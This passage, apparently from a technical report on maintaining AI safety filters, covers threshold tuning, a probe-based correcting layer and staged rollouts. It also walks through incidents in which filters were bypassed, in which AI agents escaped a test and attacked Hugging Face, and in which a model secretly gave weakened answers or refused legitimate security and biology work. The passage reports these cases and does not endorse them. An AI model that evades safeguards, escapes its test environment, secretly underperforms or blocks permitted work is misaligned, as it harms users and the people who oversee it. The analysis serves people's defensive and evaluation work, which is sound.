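| Edit the written policy | Verdicts that follow the wrong rule | Works directly only if the filter reads a policy |
| Add a correcting layer | Errors that follow a pattern | Hundreds of labels or more, and ideally access to the filter's internal activity |
| Retrain the filter | Kinds of text the filter has never learned to judge | Labels, computing power and the risk of new errors |
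| Replace the filter | A filter that is too weak or no longer available | New categories, scores, thresholds and connections |

An operator can move a threshold in minutes, but this doesn't change the order of the scores. If the filter gives a harmless question 0.9 and a real threat 0.6, any threshold that catches the threat also blocks the question.

Setting separate thresholds for different groups of requests can reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, the invented chatbot's filter flagged 4.8% of harmless requests in Spanish and 0.8% of other harmless requests. Raising the threshold for Spanish alone until its rate fell to 0.8% would remove about 2,000 of the 9,990 daily false alarms. But the filter would miss more harmful requests in Spanish, and the operator would need Spanish test items to find out how many.

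When a filter applies a rule that doesn't suit the product, the obvious fix is to edit the policy. With a filter like gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator of a vaccine assistant could add a sentence saying that users are allowed to repeat a myth when asking whether it's true. Because the model reads the whole policy each time, editing one rule can also change verdicts on unrelated texts, so the operator has to rerun all its test items, not just those about vaccines. An ordinary classifier has to be retrained to apply a new rule.

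Retraining can correct errors that no change of threshold would fix. The self-harm detector that Zhang and Ren studied caught 83 of 89 harmful log entries after retraining, up from 32. But a retrained filter may start to misclassify texts it used to classify correctly.

### Correcting verdicts without retraining

In August 2026, Sandoval and Topcu proposed a correcting layer called Regime-Conditional Verification. It wraps around an existing guard model and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. An operator builds and runs it in four steps:

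1. Label a set of prompts and answers under the operator's own policy, and record where the filter's verdicts disagree with the labels.
2. Train one small probe on the items that the filter passed and another on the items that it blocked. Each probe reads the filter's internal activity and learns to recognize the filter's mistakes.
3. Calibrate both probes so that their outputs can serve as probabilities.
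4. In use, reverse any verdict that has less than a 50% chance of being right.

The wrapper needs one probe for passes and another for blocks because the signs that harmful text was wrongly passed differ from the signs that harmless text was wrongly blocked. Separate probes did better than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons.

The method relies on information in a guard model's internal activity that its verdict does not use. Guard models start out as general language models, and they retain some of what they learned about text after specialized training. A probe can use this information to apply a rule that the filter does not apply.

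The researchers tested the wrapper on three open filters and two public datasets. GPT-5 Nano, a small general model from OpenAI, produced the reference labels by applying the written policy. In the table, agreement is the share of verdicts that match those labels.

| Filter and dataset | Agreement, before → after | Earlier misses caught | False alarm rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
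| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

At best, the wrapper caught 81% of the harmful requests the filter had missed, but the false alarm rate rose to nearly five times its earlier level. On the invented chatbot, a rise of 7 percentage points in that rate would block about 70,000 more harmless requests a day and catch at most 50 more harmful ones. An operator would have to calibrate the wrapper on its own traffic, where a passed request is much less likely to be harmful. The wrapper would then reverse fewer verdicts and probably catch a smaller share of the misses.

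The share of misses caught also leaves out harmful items that the filter had blocked and the wrapper then released. The agreement figures include those errors, but they are measured against GPT-5 Nano's labels. When the researchers scored the same verdicts against human labels, agreement fell in at least two of the six combinations. The wrapper seems to have learned some of GPT-5 Nano's mistakes along with the policy.

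The wrapper can also add a rule to a filter. The researchers' policy forbids an AI model from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were not trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their detection rate was about 12 points lower for it than for the rules they were trained on. With the wrapper, their detection rate for the new rule came within 1.8 points of their original rate for the existing rules. A gap remained on WildGuardMix.

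Sandoval and Topcu then tested how often a repair was enough by simulating changes in traffic for one filter, Llama Guard 3. They held ten categories of harm out of the wrapper's training and added them to recorded traffic one at a time, ten times each, for 100 episodes. After a drift alarm, they labelled 300 items and updated the probes, making up to four attempts. They accepted an update if, compared with before the change, the detection rate had fallen by no more than 5 points and the false alarm rate had risen by no more than 5 points.

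This succeeded in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 times on the first attempt. The median episode took 600 labels, or about 20 hours of review at two minutes each. With more labels, 87 episodes succeeded, and the other 13 failed even with all the available data.

The updated probes detected more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successes, and the median gain across all 79 was 1.4 points. In the other 35, the old probes may already have been close to the required standard. Chance also played a part, because detection rates measured on 300 items had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance.

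The researchers retrained the filter itself in only one episode, after updating the probes with 3,720 labels had produced no gain. Retraining raised the filter's detection rate by 6.3 points, but it also pushed the false alarm rate above the limit in four of five runs. Adding a newly fitted wrapper brought all five runs within the limits, so even a retrained filter may need further correction.

Repair can also stop working as more categories are added. In five tests, the researchers added one category after another and kept repairing the same system. The number of successful repairs ranged from none to four. Three of the tests ended with a category that required retraining, and two with a category that never set off the alarm.

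Detection would probably be harder in real traffic. The simulated campaigns grew on a fixed schedule to 30% of traffic, and the alarm typically came when they had reached 11.5%. On the invented chatbot, only 0.1% of requests are harmful, so 600 labels from random traffic would usually include one harmful request or none. Each text in the simulation was a single exchange in English, and nobody adapted their requests to get past the filter.

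The wrapper also needs access to the filter's internal activity, which hosted services don't provide. For a version that used only the filter's scores, the share of earlier misses caught was 9 to 49 percentage points lower, because a filter's scores often show high confidence even when it misses something.

### Releasing a change

Even a small repair can have side effects, so an operator should release it in stages.

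**1. The operator runs a regression set**, a fixed collection of labelled items that includes every serious error it has confirmed. It runs the old and new versions on the set and counts the items that only one of them gets right. Suppose the new version catches 40 harmful items that the old one missed but misses 25 that the old one caught. The detection rate has gone up, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. The 25 new misses also matter in themselves, because they may all be in one language or all concern self-harm. For the worst kinds of harm, the operator can require the new version to catch everything the old one caught.

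**2. Comparing both versions in shadow mode.** The old version continues to act. Reviewers only need to read the requests on which the two versions disagree, because the change doesn't affect the rest.

Suppose the new version would allow 4,000 requests a day that the old one blocks, and block 1,000 that the old one allows. Reviewers read 200 from each group, which takes about 13 hours. If one of the 200 newly allowed requests is harmful, the operator would estimate 20 new misses a day, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 110. The operator would need a larger sample before concluding the change is safe.

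**3. Give the new version to a few users.** A partial rollout shows how people react to the new blocks and whether the product handles those blocks correctly. The operator should assign each user, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise someone who repeats a blocked question could get different verdicts.

A partial rollout reveals extra false alarms much faster than extra misses. If the new version ran for 5% of the invented chatbot's users, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 500 false alarms a day. A rate of 1.2% would produce about 600, and the operator would probably notice the difference within a day or two. The same users send only about 50 harmful requests a day, so if misses doubled, they would rise from two or three a day to five, and most would go unseen. The operator therefore has to rely on the regression set and the shadow comparison to detect extra misses.

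**4. Rollback rule.** Before the rollout, the operator should set a rule that specifies which measurements would end it, who can end it and which version to restore. For example, the operator might restore the old filter if a test item from the worst category gets through the new version, or if the new version's alert rate exceeds the old one's by a quarter.

The rule also has to specify the period over which alerts are counted. In the 5% group, the invented chatbot's filter raises about 23 alerts an hour, and that number would rise by more than a quarter by chance alone in about one hour out of eight. Over a full day, with about 547 alerts, a chance rise of that size would almost never happen. The operator should save the old filter together with its threshold, policy and settings, because restoring only some of these could create a combination that nobody has tested.

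### Claude Fable 5, from June to September 2026

Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5 and operates products that use it, so it could itself change the model, the filter and the policy. When it launched the model on June 9, 2026, Anthropic chose cautious settings for the filter. Requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities went to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

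Early data showed that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, however, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had triggered the filter. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described the 5% as a false positive rate and reported many more blocks on legitimate security work.

The 5% counts sessions, not requests, and includes fallbacks that Anthropic intended, so it isn't a false alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, and the rate in some fields could be much higher. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and every one of them triggered a fallback, the average could still be below 5%.

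Fable 5 also had a restriction on requests about developing advanced AI models. When it applied, users got a deliberately weakened answer without being told. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers found the restriction in the model's 319-page safety document and objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's real ability.

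Anthropic apologized and, a day after launch, replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Visibility also helps the operator maintain the filter, because users can't report a false alarm if they don't know that a filter has acted. At a million requests a day, a hidden filter that acts on 0.03% of them could make 300 errors a day that nobody could appeal. The argument for hiding the restriction was that people trying to copy the model can learn from a visible block that the filter has detected them.

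On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company didn't say how many more harmless coding requests it flags. The 99% figure is essentially a regression test result, so it shows that the repair worked on a known error but not how the filter would handle errors that haven't been found yet.

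The severity of the error is also debatable. Anthropic considers the gap minor because, it says, several less capable models could produce the results in Amazon's report. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The company also opened a program for outside researchers to report ways around the filter, and these reports can supply new regression items.

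On August 7, Anthropic announced a more thorough fix to its biology classifier. It had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5.

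The announcement reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by 85% in Anthropic's tests, but it gives no miss rate before or after the change. It says only that the company verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. If the old filter had blocked 1,000 requests, the new one would block about 150. The reduction would be 85% whether the 850 released requests were all harmless or included a few harmful ones.

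Anthropic later described the figure differently, writing in *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, that the filter fires 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, including intended ones. Both descriptions could be true if nearly all fallbacks came from elementary questions.

The September release, Fable 5.1, also came with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a change in policy, because users may now look for weaknesses in source code, though they may not develop attacks that exploit them. The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, but blocks on requests that the old policy prohibited were correct at the time, so they were not false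 positives.

An operator can separate the effect of a new filter from the effect of a new policy by labelling one set of requests under the new policy and running the old and new filters on it. Any difference in false alarms comes from the filter, since the policy is the same for both.

This time Anthropic also published test results for harmful requests. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the new filter "fully saturate[s]" a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning that it catches essentially all of them. The filter also blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's filter did, though more than Opus 5's. Results for both harmful and harmless requests are much more informative than a fall in fallbacks alone. Still, a nearly perfect score can't show whether the filter has become slightly worse at harder cases.

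The system card attributes the remaining false alarms partly to a wide safety margin, which Anthropic chose because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. This caution has put off some customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

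### When the provider changes the filter

Anthropic announced most of these changes, but an operator that rents a filter may notice a change only in its own logs. *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026) describes a possible case at the electronics company LG. Microsoft's filter had been blocking two harmless questions in Korean, one about technology news and one about news from Yemen, rating their violence "high". In January, the same questions passed, rated "low", although Lee's team hadn't changed its settings.

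Lee asked whether the filter had improved, got worse or developed a temporary fault. A week later, a Microsoft moderator supplied settings that blocked the prompts and closed the case. The moderator didn't say whether Microsoft had changed the classifier, so the cause is unconfirmed. The lower rating looks like an improvement for these two harmless prompts, and blocking them again would bring back two false alarms. But the same change could also have lowered the ratings of real threats, and Lee couldn't have found that out by testing only harmless prompts.

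OpenAI warns developers in its moderation guide that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds after an update. One such update came in 2024, when OpenAI introduced its current model and recalibrated the scores to reflect how likely a text was to belong to a category.

Recalibration can make an old threshold useless even if the filter still ranks texts in the same order. Suppose a provider applies the temperature scaling described earlier, with a constant of 6. A text that used to score 0.9 now scores 0.59. An operator that blocks at 0.9 would block only texts that used to score above 0.99999, and would have to lower its threshold to 0.59 to restore the old behavior.

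In practice, a new model ranks texts in a different order, so no threshold restores the old behavior exactly. The operator can run both versions on the same labelled texts and choose a new threshold that gives an acceptable false alarm rate. The operator then needs to check the detection rate again, because two versions with the same false alarm rate can miss different amounts of harmful text.

The operator can make this comparison only while the old version is available. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists both "omni-moderation-latest" and a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". Naming the dated version in each request, which developers call **version pinning**, lets the operator decide when to switch. Pinning also delays improvements, so the operator has to test new versions from time to time.

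An operator that uses "latest" may not be able to tell from its logs when the model changed. In the example response in OpenAI's guide, the model field only repeats "omni-moderation-latest". Running the same test items every day would at least show the date the scores changed.

### Perspective API, before and after its closure

The best-documented example of unannounced changes is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied the service. It found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without offering fixed versions or publishing a list of changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't cover all of them there.

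The review describes a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a public collection of prompts that earlier researchers had run through the service. The texts were identical, but about 10,000 labels changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed, so a model could have appeared to become safer or less safe even if its developer had not changed it.

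Rescoring the same texts shows that a filter changed but not whether it improved. The newer version may have corrected thousands of false alarms or begun to miss real abuse, and only new human labels could show which. Waibl and colleagues likewise couldn't explain GPT-5.2's drop between their two rounds of testing. An operator that tracks a filter over time therefore needs to save the texts, scores and labels, as well as the software that turns scores into verdicts.

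Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February and offers no direct help with migration. It says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Not every operator heard from Jigsaw that the Perspective API was closing. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one forum owner reported noticing the announcement while turning off the Perspective plugin. Others in the thread recommended general AI models as a replacement.

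A general model won't reproduce Perspective's results. Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of a conversation, so a filter for hate speech or dangerous instructions may pass much of what Perspective flagged. Operators can't reuse their old thresholds either, because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic. A filter that processes the whole text may also find abuse that Perspective missed, because Perspective processed only the first 501 characters, a limit that its documentation didn't mention.

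To replace Perspective, an operator can run it and the new filter on the same comments until the closing date and have people label a sample of the disagreements. The operator should also save Perspective's scores, since it can't obtain them afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which operators that start too late can use instead. Running a new filter on some of those texts would show roughly how its results differ from Perspective's, but not how often they would differ on the operator's own forum.

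## Failures in released products

A regression set contains only errors the operator already knows about. The operator learns of other errors when customers, researchers or journalists encounter them. Four such cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to trace each one from the failure to the attempted repair.

News reports usually say that a product's "guardrails" or "safeguards" failed. Those words can mean a safety filter, the model's own refusals or the instructions the operator gave the model, and outsiders often can't tell which failed. The causes listed in the table are therefore outsiders' judgments, and most cases have more than one cause.

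| Product | Operator | Main cause | Who reported it first | Result of outside checks after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a talking toy bear | FoloToy | Untested usage | A consumer group | Better behavior |
| Grok's image tool | xAI and X | Missing coverage | Users | Still failing in parts of the product |
| ChatGPT's image tool | OpenAI | Slow response | A security company | Still failing |
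| Claude models, used to investigate a cyberattack | Anthropic | Wrong policy | A customer | None reported |

### A toy bear in long conversations

FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. In the autumn of 2025, the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose other models. As the operator, FoloToy had to keep the conversation suitable for children even though the model was built for older users. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, but it let toymakers build products on them.

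In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. One toy couldn't stay connected to the internet. In short conversations, the other three mostly avoided questions about sex, drugs and violence or referred the user to an adult. But in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. It also told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches in a home.

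The other two toys did better in long conversations. Curio's Grok, a toy rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, stayed within its limits throughout. Miko 3, a robot, seemed to forget each exchange immediately, which may make it less engaging but gives conversations little chance to drift. Even so, it told testers where to find matches when they had set the user's age to five.

OpenAI had described this weakness in August 2025, three months before the toy report. It said its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Murray and colleagues see the same weakness in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who received guidance on suicide from ChatGPT.

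OpenAI's statement concerns the model's training, but separate filters have a similar problem. In the *LongGuard* tests, filters missed more harmful passages when the passages were surrounded by harmless text. A toymaker therefore needs to test long conversations whichever safeguard it relies on. FoloToy either did not do this before launch or missed what PIRG's staff found within an hour.

FoloToy described the problem as a response to "certain edge-case prompts". Murray and colleagues partly agree, since they think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Their tests don't show that any child heard such answers. But the bear went well beyond what the testers had asked, so a child could have heard the worst material without asking for it.

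OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear, spent a week reviewing its safeguards and then resumed sales. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says the company tightened its content rules and now enforces them through a cloud service, where users can't change them.

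The model seems to have changed too, though reports disagree about the replacement. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two GPT-5.1 models among the bear's options. AFP reported in *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* that FoloToy said on its website that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

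PIRG tested the bear again and found it "better behaved", as quoted by FoloToy. This is good evidence that the bear improved, since PIRG had no reason to flatter the company, but it doesn't show whether the new rules or the new model helped.

A retest can also miss a fault that occurs only sometimes. PIRG warns that chatbot-powered toys can behave differently from day to day, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

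### Image restrictions that covered part of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can also use on his social network X. In the summer of 2025, xAI added an image generator with a mode for adult content. Blocking all nudity would have defeated the mode's purpose, so the safeguards had to distinguish permitted adult images from sexualized images of real people.

Users complained that Grok was turning photographs of women and children into sexualized images. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a Grok post that read "we've identified lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company's engineers had found. On January 14, 2026, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

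Two days later, Tsimitakis (2026) wrote in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* that X had blocked such images in its Grok chatbot but that the feature was reportedly still available in other applications. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, also found that people could still use Grok to make sexualized images of individuals.

In early February, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) says that the chatbot still produced sexualized images at times, even after the reporters told it that the people shown didn't consent. However, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood" of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

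If one part of a product improves but another does not, a new filter may cover only some of the traffic, or the operator may apply a looser policy or threshold to private conversations. The operator can check its logs to find out which. If the filter recorded no verdict for a request, the problem is coverage, and if it recorded a pass, the problem is the policy, the threshold or the filter's accuracy.

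Outsiders can see Grok's public posts more easily than any other part of the product. Restricting those posts reduces the harm from images spreading, but it also reduces complaints, so an operator that judged the repair by complaints could mistakenly believe it had fixed the whole product.

AI Forensics also analyzed a sample of Grok's output from mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority of it showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Because the tool had a mode for adult content, this finding is better evidence of how people used it than of how often its restrictions failed. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many requests for prohibited images Grok received and how many it fulfilled.

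### A repair to ChatGPT that didn't hold

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT forbid erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for contexts such as science, history, news and art. In spring 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, got ChatGPT to produce images of severe injuries and apparent sexual violence.

Mindgard's founder said that the request looked innocent and didn't specify any such content, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. If so, a filter on requests would have had little to detect. A check on the finished image would have been much more likely to stop it.

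Mindgard reported the problem in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request they had reported, but they found the block easy to get around. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC asked about the images in June, but the researchers said these were also incomplete. Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which reprints the BBC's report, includes a redacted image that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt.

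Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from publicity about such failures. But the BBC also reviewed examples of the images, and OpenAI didn't dispute that there was a problem to fix.

It is less clear why the repair took so long. An automated reply doesn't prove that nobody was working on the problem. OpenAI may have tried a first fix quickly, but that fix seems to have failed because it was too narrow. Mindgard describes a similar sequence with nude images of real people, in which OpenAI said it had fixed the problem but the researchers found that another method still worked.

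A narrow block can still be a sensible first step, because an operator can introduce it within hours while preparing a broader repair. Before closing the case, the operator should test the repair on many requests that lead to the same kind of image. It should also test harmless requests for medical or historical pictures, since a broader block may stop those too.

Even a quick and thorough fix might not last. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the organization Humane Intelligence and wasn't involved in Mindgard's research, called the companies' task "mountainous" and said that people often respond to better protections by developing new ways around them.

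### Filters that blocked a security investigation

Safety filters can also fail by blocking too much. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face didn't yet know where the attack had come from. To reconstruct the attack, the company had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands.

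Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Anthropic runs filters on these models that are meant to stop people from using them for cyberattacks. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models "refused a large part of that work". According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker.

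Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

*The safety penalty*, a blog post from Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay and says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The refusals must have caused some delay, but how much is uncertain.

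The filters may have recognized the attack commands correctly. If so, the mistake was in the policy, which didn't distinguish between people trying to carry out an attack and people investigating one. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped, because identical commands get the same score whoever submits them.

One solution is to verify who the user is. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way around the filters, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Another is to base the policy on the task, so that a user may ask what a command did but not how to improve it. That is harder to enforce, because an explanation of an attack can also help someone repeat it. The cybersecurity filter that Anthropic introduced in September lets users look for weaknesses in source code, but that doesn't show whether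 it would accept a log full of real attacks.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion, saying the case showed there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune that security teams can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The company's own disclosure is more cautious, saying that the incident isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

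The case shows that a filter blocked legitimate work, but not how many attacks the same filter prevented. A filter that accepted anyone's claim to be an investigator would give little protection, since an attacker could make the same claim.

Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse. An average over ordinary weeks could be misleadingly low, because few requests in those weeks contain much attack code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* more usefully recommends testing the model on real malicious material before an emergency and keeping a local model ready.

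The provider is unlikely to notice such a problem from its alert totals. Suppose Hugging Face had sent its log to the invented chatbot in batches of 100 events, and the filter had blocked all 170 requests. The day's alerts would have risen by only 1.6%, from 10,940 to 11,110.

Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers. Its own workaround didn't change the filters for other companies that need to investigate attacks.

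### Who noticed first

Outsiders first reported all four failures and ran all the published checks of the repairs. FoloToy and OpenAI may have run their own tests, but a company's statement that it has strengthened its safeguards is much weaker evidence than a description of what it tested and how often the product still failed.

Operators have little reason to announce a fault that they find in their own logs and repair the same day. So although outsiders noticed the fault first in all four cases, this doesn't show that they usually do. Cloudflare, as an exception, announced that its filter was failing, probably because it publishes the status of its services for customers.

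Outsiders are still better placed to recognize some kinds of failure. A consumer group can spend an hour talking to a toy, and a security team knows that the malicious code it submits is evidence. The operator might see only a long conversation with no alerts, or a blocked request that looks like a correct block. The operator can act on outsiders' reports only if they reach someone who can investigate, and Mindgard's first report received an automated answer.

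### What incidents can't show

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they don't include the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Even when it works as specified, the invented chatbot's filter misses 50 harmful requests a day, or 18,250 a year, any one of which is enough for a news story.

The chance of a public incident also depends on how much traffic a product gets. If one miss in 100,000 ends up in the news, the invented chatbot would have about a 17% chance of at least one news story a year. A chatbot with the same filter and ten times the traffic would have an 84% chance. Readers might conclude that the larger product was less safe, though the two filters were equally accurate.

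Failures involving famous companies, disturbing images or products for children also attract more attention than an insurance chatbot giving a few customers dangerous advice. Incident databases can have the same bias when they rely on news coverage. For example, OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is based on the Reuters investigation. A rise in the number of such entries could mean more failures or more reporting.

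False alarms are probably even less visible. People whose harmless questions get blocked often rephrase them or give up, and a chatbot's refusal to answer rarely makes the news. Hugging Face's case became known because the company was already explaining a major attack to the public. A small firm with the same problem might have posted about it on a support forum, as Rota did about the vaccine assistant.

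Planned tests come closer to measuring a failure rate because testers know how many answers they examined. Common Sense Media, an American organization that reviews media for families, found that 27% of the AI toy outputs in its tests were inappropriate for children. But testers choose questions that are likely to reveal problems, so the share in ordinary play could be much lower. Murray and colleagues likewise call the answers they published "simply a sample".

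A single incident can still disprove a claim that a product never produces a certain kind of content, and it can give other operators a reason to test for the same fault. For example, a toymaker that knows of no problems with its product can copy PIRG's approach by holding hour-long conversations with it before children use it.

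## Judging a filter from outside: evidence and legal duties

Auditors, buyers and regulators usually can't read a product's traffic or look inside its filter, so they depend on the operator's documents and measurements and on whatever tests they can run themselves. To judge this evidence, they need a testable claim that the filter, in a specific configuration and on specific traffic, keeps harm below a stated level.

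The operator of the invented chatbot might claim that its filter lets through fewer than 100 harmful requests a day. Each part of that claim needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| This filter | Name and version, with test results for that version | The provider has since replaced the model |
| This configuration | Live thresholds, policy and settings, and the share of traffic that reaches the filter | The tests used stricter settings, or some features bypass the filter |
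| This traffic | Error rates on a labelled sample of the product's own requests | The test contained other kinds of text |
| Fewer than 100 a day | An upper limit on misses, from a random sample of passed requests | The best estimate is below 100, but the upper limit is above it |

The claim is true if every request reaches the filter and the filter never goes down. With the coverage gap and outages in the earlier example, about 149 harmful requests a day get through, so the claim is false even though the filter is the same.

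Small doubts about each part also add up. If an assessor thinks each of the four parts has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 66% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they are not. Assessors usually make the best use of their time by checking the weakest part first.

### Safety cases

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a **safety case** as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment" (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)). A safety case for a filter in one product therefore doesn't show that the filter is safe in another.

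Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an example with a hypothetical developer. The danger is that a beginner spends weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The developer's safeguards include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. It claims that, with these safeguards, the assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of risk. Three claims support this:

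1. The assistant could add that much risk only by helping beginners along one particular route to harm.
2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place and working.

Most of the evidence concerns the second claim. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and gives them a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes. It measures account bans separately, since constant bans would interrupt the testers' work, and then increases each tester's total time by the delay that bans would cause. The developer uses these results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow down a real user.

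The researchers then convert this delay into risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Without safeguards, a user makes *Q* requests per day. If getting *r* requests answered takes an extra *E*(*r*) days with safeguards, then

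*p*with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*without(*r*/*Q*).

The user takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and fewer people persist that long. The risk the assistant adds is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and those who persist long enough succeed half the time. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

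| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
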